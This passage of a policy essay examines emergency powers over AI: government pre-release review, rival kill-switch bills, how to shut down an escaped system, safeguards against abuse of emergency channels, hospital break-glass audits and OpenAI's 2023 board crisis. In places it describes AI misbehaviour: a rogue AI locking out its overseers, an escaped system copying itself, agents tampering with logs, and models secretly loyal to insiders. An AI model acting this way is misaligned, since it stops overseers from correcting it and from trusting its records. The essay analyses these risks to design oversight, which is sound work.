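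In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026), an AI governance consultant, accepts that the government may reasonably review models that could help hackers. In an early test, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks, well under the 30-day limit. But De Mooy objects that nobody has defined when the 30 days start, what would justify extending them, or what happens when they run out.

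GPT-5.6 came out while officials were still writing the framework, so its release tested their informal practice, not the finished rules. Those rules may answer De Mooy's questions, but outsiders cannot check. In September, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the White House had finalised the framework in August without releasing it. In mid-October, Conner still could not tell which models the framework covered, and called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

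The order states that it does not create any mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. De Mooy suspects that companies cooperate because resisting would be worse for them, and ARI claims that the administration regularly prevents releases based on unspecified criteria. A company that has just seen the government shut off a rival's models may not feel free to refuse. If the wait is voluntary in name only, it needs a fixed end as much as a compulsory wait would.

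De Mooy wants model reviews to work much like a blockchain timelock. The government would have a maximum period to review a model, after which the developer could release it. To hold the model back longer, officials would have to name a law that allows it and explain why that law applies. Every review would end in a written decision to allow release, attach conditions, limit the release, delay it for a set time or restrict the model under a named law.

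If release is allowed by default when the waiting period ends, a company could benefit from answering officials' questions slowly. Reviewers who find something worrying on day 29 and need another week to understand it could also have to choose between allowing the release and using an emergency power. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the government issue a provisional order after only a preliminary determination that a catastrophic risk is imminent, but a reviewer who merely suspects a problem could not yet determine that. A single short extension, with written reasons, would deal with this case better than stretching an emergency power to cover it.

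The government also chooses who gets early access to restricted models. De Mooy counts roughly 100 organisations with such access and says there are no published criteria for joining them. These organisations can strengthen their defences before attackers get the model, but they also get a head start on their competitors. The longer the restricted period lasts, the more valuable early access becomes, and the more tempted officials are to give it to firms they like.

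De Mooy doesn't ask the government to publish everything. Export rules have long included public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while officials have kept their assessment methods secret. A similar public threshold for AI would let developers know whether to expect a review without revealing the reviewers' findings to hackers.

### Would an order stop anything?

Supporters of shutdown powers argue that there is no dependable alternative. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, ARI's president, who backed the AI Kill Switch Act: "Advanced AI models should never be deployed without a reliable off switch". Such measures may also be popular. Frazier and Lisa Klaassen cite a poll taken after the summer's incidents in which half of American adults wanted AI development paused.

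Each July bill defines its kill switch fairly clearly, despite Frazier and Klaassen's complaint that lawmakers' kill switches are ill-defined, but the two bills conflict. The FRONTIER Act gives the decision to the Commerce Department, and the AI Kill Switch Act gives it to Homeland Security. If Congress passed both as drafted, the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity rule could invalidate a Homeland Security order based on an imminent catastrophic risk, because the AI Kill Switch Act does not mention section 8. The two departments could then be arguing about jurisdiction during an emergency.

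Other critics think the switch itself is dangerous. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues this against the AI Kill Switch Act. The danger depends on how companies build the switch. Under the bill, the company would carry out each order and officials would have no direct control of the switch, so an attacker would have to break into the company or forge an order. The bill has no rule for verifying that an order is genuine, though the department could add one.

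A real order could also do great damage if hospitals or power companies relied on the model. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the department to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules. When the department issues an order, however, the bill requires only that the action be proportionate to the incident, and this requirement does not mention harm from the shutdown itself.

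The same article imagines a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. Ordering the company to stop the AI would achieve nothing, because the company would already be trying to. Somebody would have to cut off the hardware. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to an escaped AI system. If private firms did not act voluntarily, the realistic route would be through the courts.

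Even a lawful order to cut the power might fail, because officials would first have to find the computers running the system. Colgan and colleagues also point to two recent events in which data centres lost their connection to the grid and kept running on backup power. They criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision.

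*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes what using emergency powers over AI would involve. Different organisations control the chips, data centres, networks and software that an AI system needs, and each can act narrowly or broadly. A network operator can block one address or disconnect many, and a data centre operator can turn off one chip or the whole building. Blocking an address or an account may be enough to stop a criminal using a commercial model. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its developer's knowledge may require several organisations to act together, and officials would need to know in advance whom to call.

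Orders under both July bills apply mainly to the developer. The FRONTIER Act also binds anyone who knowingly acts with the developer in the forbidden use, which might include a cloud company that kept running the model. But neither bill requires cloud companies, network operators or data centres to prepare for an order or take part in drills.

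## What keeps an emergency channel from being abused?

Suppose that governments, cloud companies and data centres did prepare, so that an order to stop a model took effect within minutes. A malicious order would then take effect just as quickly. An emergency channel can fail in four ways:

- Somebody declares an emergency that does not exist, as Yoon did in Seoul.
- Somebody uses a real emergency for another purpose, as Trujillo did after the hurricane.
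- A measure that people needed at first never ends.
- The people who hold the power don't dare to use it.

Most safeguards against misuse make a power slower, more laborious or riskier to use, so they also make people less willing to use it in a real crisis. Designers will probably hear more about overuse than about failures to act. A company that loses a month's revenue to a needless halt will complain loudly, but if nobody orders a necessary halt, the public learns of the mistake only if harm follows and someone traces it back. Designers may therefore keep adding safeguards past the point where they help.

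### Someone else has to declare it

In Rome, a consul who agreed there was an emergency had to give the emergency power to somebody else. Some computer security experts want a similar rule. Many organisations keep a few powerful accounts ready for emergencies, and *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) argues that these accounts often contribute to the incidents they are meant to solve. Anyone who steals one can use its powers when there is no emergency, and an attacker who breached Microsoft used an account of this type. The paper proposes removing all standing permissions from these accounts. Their holders could only request temporary access, which several people would have to approve, and each request would immediately alert the security team.

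Splitting the decision between two people works only if they can disagree in practice. At an AI company, both may own shares, and one may be able to dismiss the other. They may also rely on the same evidence, and if they read a forged log, both will make the same mistake. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs in July 2026, so the second person needs records that the suspect system cannot alter.

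A second signature also takes time, especially at night. One compromise is to let a single person act alone, with the measure lapsing after an hour unless someone else confirms it. But an hour is long enough to rewrite all of a company's rules, so this arrangement suits pauses much better than rule changes.

### A few insiders with a powerful model

Requiring several people to agree also assumes that someone who wants to abuse power needs other people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this need. Anyone trying to seize a country illegally has so far needed soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and enough refusals can defeat the attempt. If AI systems could do these people's work, one person or a small group could seize power without their consent.

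Davidson and his co-authors describe three routes to seizing power with AI. A head of state could openly replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. The leaders of an AI project could keep its best models for themselves and use them to plan strategy or hack opponents. Or an insider could train models to be secretly loyal to him and wait for governments and armies to adopt them. Models that help build their successors could also pass this secret loyalty on.

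The argument depends on AI becoming good enough to replace people in many kinds of work, including work that now takes armed force, and on one group having a large lead. If several rivals have similar models, each can help detect and resist the others, so the paper recommends sharing powerful capabilities among independent parties. It also recommends training models to refuse to help with coups and auditing them for hidden loyalties. Today, colleagues may well notice an attempt to corrupt a model, but as AI does more of a company's research, fewer people see each change.

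If the argument is even partly right, nobody at an AI company, including the chief executive, should be able to act alone to change whom a model obeys or what it refuses to do. A written policy is not enough, since xAI had one when somebody rewrote Grok's instructions at night. The software that installs changes would have to reject any that lacked a second person's approval, and record each change where no insider could erase the entry. An emergency clause that suspended this review would let a disloyal insider avoid it.

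Insiders could abuse a halt as well. Someone who cuts off every other user while keeping his own access to the strongest model has gained power without changing any rules. A halt should therefore also apply to the people who order it, except for the access they need to investigate, and someone else should be able to monitor that access.

### A power that can only stop things

In many designs, whoever can act alone may only stop things. They may pause a system or cancel a decision, but may not install new code, rewrite a rule or move money. The ENS council's power is limited in this way and also has an expiry date. Someone who stole such a power would gain little from it, and the damage should end when the halt does.

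This reasoning assumes that a halt can be reversed and that halting does less harm than carrying on. Both assumptions usually hold for a chatbot used to write emails, but they are much less certain for a model used to protect something. The June directive switched off Mythos 5 for the partners who used it to defend computer systems, while attackers kept whatever tools they already had. If a bank had relied on the model, thieves could have broken in while it was off, and restoring the model would not have recovered what they stole.

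If a company suspends a model with strong safeguards, some customers will move to a rival with weaker ones. Some will stay there, so lifting the suspension won't undo its main effect.

Some problems can't be fixed by halting a system. In May 2026, Arbitrum's council had to replace code because proposals that voters had approved could have become unable to enter the queue, and pausing the network would not have fixed that. Similarly, if an AI company's rules bar outsiders from examining an unreleased model, but only outside specialists can tell whether it has copied itself to other computers, switching the model off would not give those specialists access.

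A general power to stop things would also let its holder stop a safety filter, a monitoring system, an audit or a vote. The rule therefore has to list what the holder may stop and exclude these safeguards.

With such a list, a stop-only power is still a good default for anyone acting alone and in a hurry. It works better when there is a fallback. In an emergency, a company could send requests to an older model, as Anthropic does when Fable 5's filter blocks one, so that customers lose some capability instead of the whole service. Cases where stopping fails call for a different power that requires more people to agree.

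### Changing a rule for a few days

A provisional rule change takes effect at once but lapses unless a different body ratifies it by a set date. British emergency regulations work this way. In the 14-day example, a committee could start the new identity check on day 2 and publish its reasons on day 3, and the check would lapse unless the board approved it by day 9. The check would stop the forgers without taking the tool away from honest customers.

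If the board fails to meet, the emergency change lapses and the old check returns on day 9, giving attackers five days to exploit its flaw before the approved replacement starts. Turning off unfiltered access until somebody decides would be safer. Treating the board's silence as approval would also avoid the gap, but then a committee that wanted a bad rule would only have to keep the board from meeting.

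American agencies that skip public comment for good cause can keep a rule in force without answering objections raised afterward. If the rule were provisional, the agency would have to persuade someone to extend it before the deadline, which would give critics a chance to influence the decision.

When an emergency rule lapses, the old rule returns, but what people did under the emergency rule is not undone. An AI company can reverse a change to a filter or a system prompt within minutes, and it can reverse a round of training if it has kept the earlier version of the model. It cannot take back a model that it has published for anyone to download. A provisional power should therefore exclude steps that can't be reversed, as well as any change to the emergency channel's own limits.

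Ratification can also become a formality. By the deadline, customers may have rebuilt their products around the new rule, making it expensive to reject. Or the committee may let the rule lapse and reissue it the next morning in slightly different words, much as the Interior Department did with its drilling ban. A bar on repeats, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would help only if someone other than the committee could enforce it.

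### An end date

An expiry date does little if the official who imposed the measure can renew it alone, as American presidents can with national emergencies. An expiry date that comes too soon also weakens the safeguard. Under a ten-day limit, a repair that takes three weeks needs two renewals, and once renewals become routine, people stop reading the justification.

An expiry date on an emergency power is riskier than one on a measure taken under it, as Balancer found. An attacker can read a public schedule and wait for the power to lapse. Ending a measure early usually does little harm if the power survives, because its holder can act again when the danger returns.

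### What hospitals found in their logs

Hospitals have long relied on written reasons and later review to control an emergency power. Their computers restrict who may open a patient's record, but staff without permission can override the restriction. This is called "break-glass" access, after the pane in front of a fire alarm. Hospitals allow it because they can't predict who will have to treat a patient, and refusing a doctor access might kill someone. The software typically prompts for a reason and logs the access, and the hospital reviews it afterwards.

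Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined a hospital's logs and found that staff used overrides too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. The logs were too large, and the recorded reasons too uninformative, for a useful audit.

Røstad later studied eight hospitals in central Norway where staff had two ways to override the access rules for patient records. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a master's thesis (Hystad, 2014), reports that one override, for ordinary care the rules had not foreseen, accounted for 17% of all look-ups in a month. Staff used the other, for real emergencies, 67 times that month. Emergency overrides in such systems usually take more effort, such as entering a password again, and Norwegian guidance tells hospitals to follow up each use as a breach of routine. One person could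 review 67 cases, and having a separate route for everyday exceptions may have kept the number that low. But the everyday route was almost impossible to supervise because staff used it so often.

Asking staff to justify opening patient records produced little information at a hospital in Buenos Aires. *Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record*, by Alassia, Benítez and colleagues, analysed 20.5 million look-ups there from July 2013 to June 2014. Staff had to give a reason for about three million of them (15%). When they typed the reason themselves, 52% of the entries were gibberish or had no clear meaning. Staff typed fewer reasons as the year went on, and many seem to have switched to the preset answer "patient under my care", which took two clicks.

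A warning can make people reconsider opening a record, at least a very sensitive one. In May 2009, a hospital in Porto began showing a warning to staff who tried to open genetic reports without being on the authorised list. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, in *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, counted 5,608 such attempts by the end of 2012. Staff gave up in 45% of them and went ahead in the rest. The logs don't show whether those who gave up were snooping or were doctors who needed the report and found another way to get it.

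One of the three heaviest users in Porto overrode the restriction 131 times in four years and always picked the same reason, that he or she belonged, or should belong, to the authorised group. This may well have been true. About nine in ten attempts came from people outside the group, so the list was probably wrong. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on automated medicine cabinets, describes nurses skipping the pharmacist's check by overriding the cabinet when nothing is urgent. Queues and confusion about the rules are among the causes. When overrides become common, the organisation should examine the ordinary rule before looking for people to blame. An AI company should do the same if its staff often switch off a safety filter for "urgent" testing.

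Making overrides more annoying can backfire. Hystad reports that staff at a hospital in southern Norway complained so much about overrides that the hospital gave people wider ordinary access than it had wanted.

### Did checking afterwards reduce misuse?

None of these studies compared misuse of overrides before and after a hospital began auditing them. The best evidence comes from a related problem, staff looking at records without any permission. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, followed 444 employees whom a large American medical centre's monitoring system had caught doing this. The centre picked about half at random and emailed them a warning the same night. Over the seven-month trial, 2% of the warned employees did it again, compared with 40% of the others.

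That is a very large effect for an email. The centre punished nobody until the trial had ended, so the staff were reacting to being noticed quickly, and perhaps to fear of what would follow. Nearly all the repeat visits were to the same patient's record, which suggests that people were curious about somebody in particular. Culbertson worked for Protenus, which sells monitoring software to hospitals. The result may not carry over to an official who misuses an emergency power for a large political or financial gain and already knows that everybody is watching.

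Reviewers must also find the abuses in a huge log. Hystad describes a pilot at Oslo University Hospital in which software scored about 7.3 million look-ups for unusual patterns. It gave 150 of them an especially high score, and managers pursued 29 of those further. Stark, Gewald and colleagues (2018), in *Misuse of 'Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals*, built a method that sorted more than 60,000 transactions at a university medical centre into plausible and questionable ones, so the centre's data protection officer no longer had to check random samples. Both methods make review manageable, but neither gives a reliable count of the abuses it missed.

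Close monitoring can harm patients. In one survey that Hystad cites, 14.7% of respondents agreed at least slightly that thinking about the log had stopped them from reading confidential information they should have read as professionals. People who fear a review may not use a power they need, and a reviewer who looks only at the log won't see that they held back. Reviewers would reduce this fear by punishing only bad faith and using honest mistakes to improve the rules.

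Newer designs are meant to make each override smaller and easier to check. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) would open only the records relevant to the emergency. *A Patient-Centric Blockchain Framework for Secure Electronic Health Record Management* (2025) would name two physicians for each emergency access, end the access automatically and set a deadline for confirming that it was justified. But its published code accepts confirmation from either of those two physicians, so no independent person has to review the access. The FRONTIER Act has a similar gap, since no court would ordinarily review a provisional order that lapses.

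### OpenAI's board in November 2023

A nurse who types gibberish as the reason for opening a patient's record still gets the record, but a board that explains its decision badly may find that nobody carries it out.

On 17 November 2023, four members of OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and removed his co-founder Greg Brockman from the board. They had the legal authority to do so immediately. The board accused Altman of not being candid with it but gave "only the vaguest of reasons", according to 9to5Mac's *Sam Altman officially rejoins the OpenAI board after internal review* (2024). More than 90% of employees demanded Altman's return and threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). They included Mira Murati, whom the board had just appointed interim chief executive. On 21 November, the board agreed to rehire Altman.

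A committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's removal, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The directors had hurried, and had not warned important people, held a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond. They had expected the removal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. WilmerHale also found that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the decision.

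WilmerHale concluded that the board's public statement had been accurate, but the statement gave too little detail to be persuasive. Employees were asked to accept a large risk to their company over a weekend, based on an accusation without details against a leader they knew. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes how the board failed to persuade executives and employees that Altman should go.

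Better reasons might not have been enough to make Altman's firing last. Many employees owned a stake in the company and stood to lose money if it collapsed, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Warning people in advance would have given Altman time to organise his supporters. The directors could have tried a smaller step, such as suspending him for two weeks during an investigation, or shown their evidence in confidence to the few executives whose help they needed. Either option would have been somewhat slower and less secret, but acting quickly and in secret gained them nothing lasting.

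The review was only a partial check. A committee of the board that kept Altman in charge commissioned it, and Fortune (2024) noted that the company published a summary of the findings. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. Future directors may conclude that using the power would be dangerous for them, even if they have a stronger case.

Davidson and his co-authors value the ability of ordinary staff to refuse orders, because it can stop a would-be dictator. At OpenAI, staff used the same ability to defeat a lawful board. A safety committee that ordered a company to withdraw its most profitable model would depend on engineers who might lose a fortune by obeying. The committee would need the engineers' trust before an emergency and evidence it could show them during one.

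### Paying for a wrongful halt

Compensation gives whoever orders a halt a reason to check the facts, and gives the halted company less reason to resist. American federal courts use it when a judge orders someone to stop doing something before hearing their side. The judge must explain in writing why the matter could not wait, and the order lapses within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good reason or the other side agrees to an extension. Whoever asked for the order must normally put up money that the court can use to compensate the other side if the order proves wrongful. The federal government is exempt from this requirement, so a company it stops cannot count on this protection.

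Sensible halts often turn out to have been unnecessary. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is about to cause $200 million of harm, and halting it costs customers $5 million. The halt is worth ordering because it prevents an average of $20 million in harm, but nine out of ten such halts will prove unnecessary. A safety committee that had to pay for the unnecessary halts out of its own budget, and got nothing for the disasters it prevented, would soon stop ordering halts.

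It would be better to compensate customers from a shared fund or an insurance policy, and to make individuals pay only if they acted in bad faith. This weakens the deterrent, because officials rarely mind spending other people's money, though whoever funds a public payout may still question it. Somebody must also decide what counts as "wrongful". The fairest test is what the decision-maker knew or could have found out at the time, but outsiders can't apply it if the finding is secret.

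Full compensation can also make a company careless, since it would earn as much from a suspended model as from a safe one. The US Department of Agriculture faces this problem with bird flu. It pays farmers for birds it destroys to contain an outbreak, but not for birds that have already died of the disease. A farmer who reports early therefore loses less than one who hides an outbreak. An AI company could have the same incentive if a fund covered its customers' losses only when the company had reported the fault promptly.
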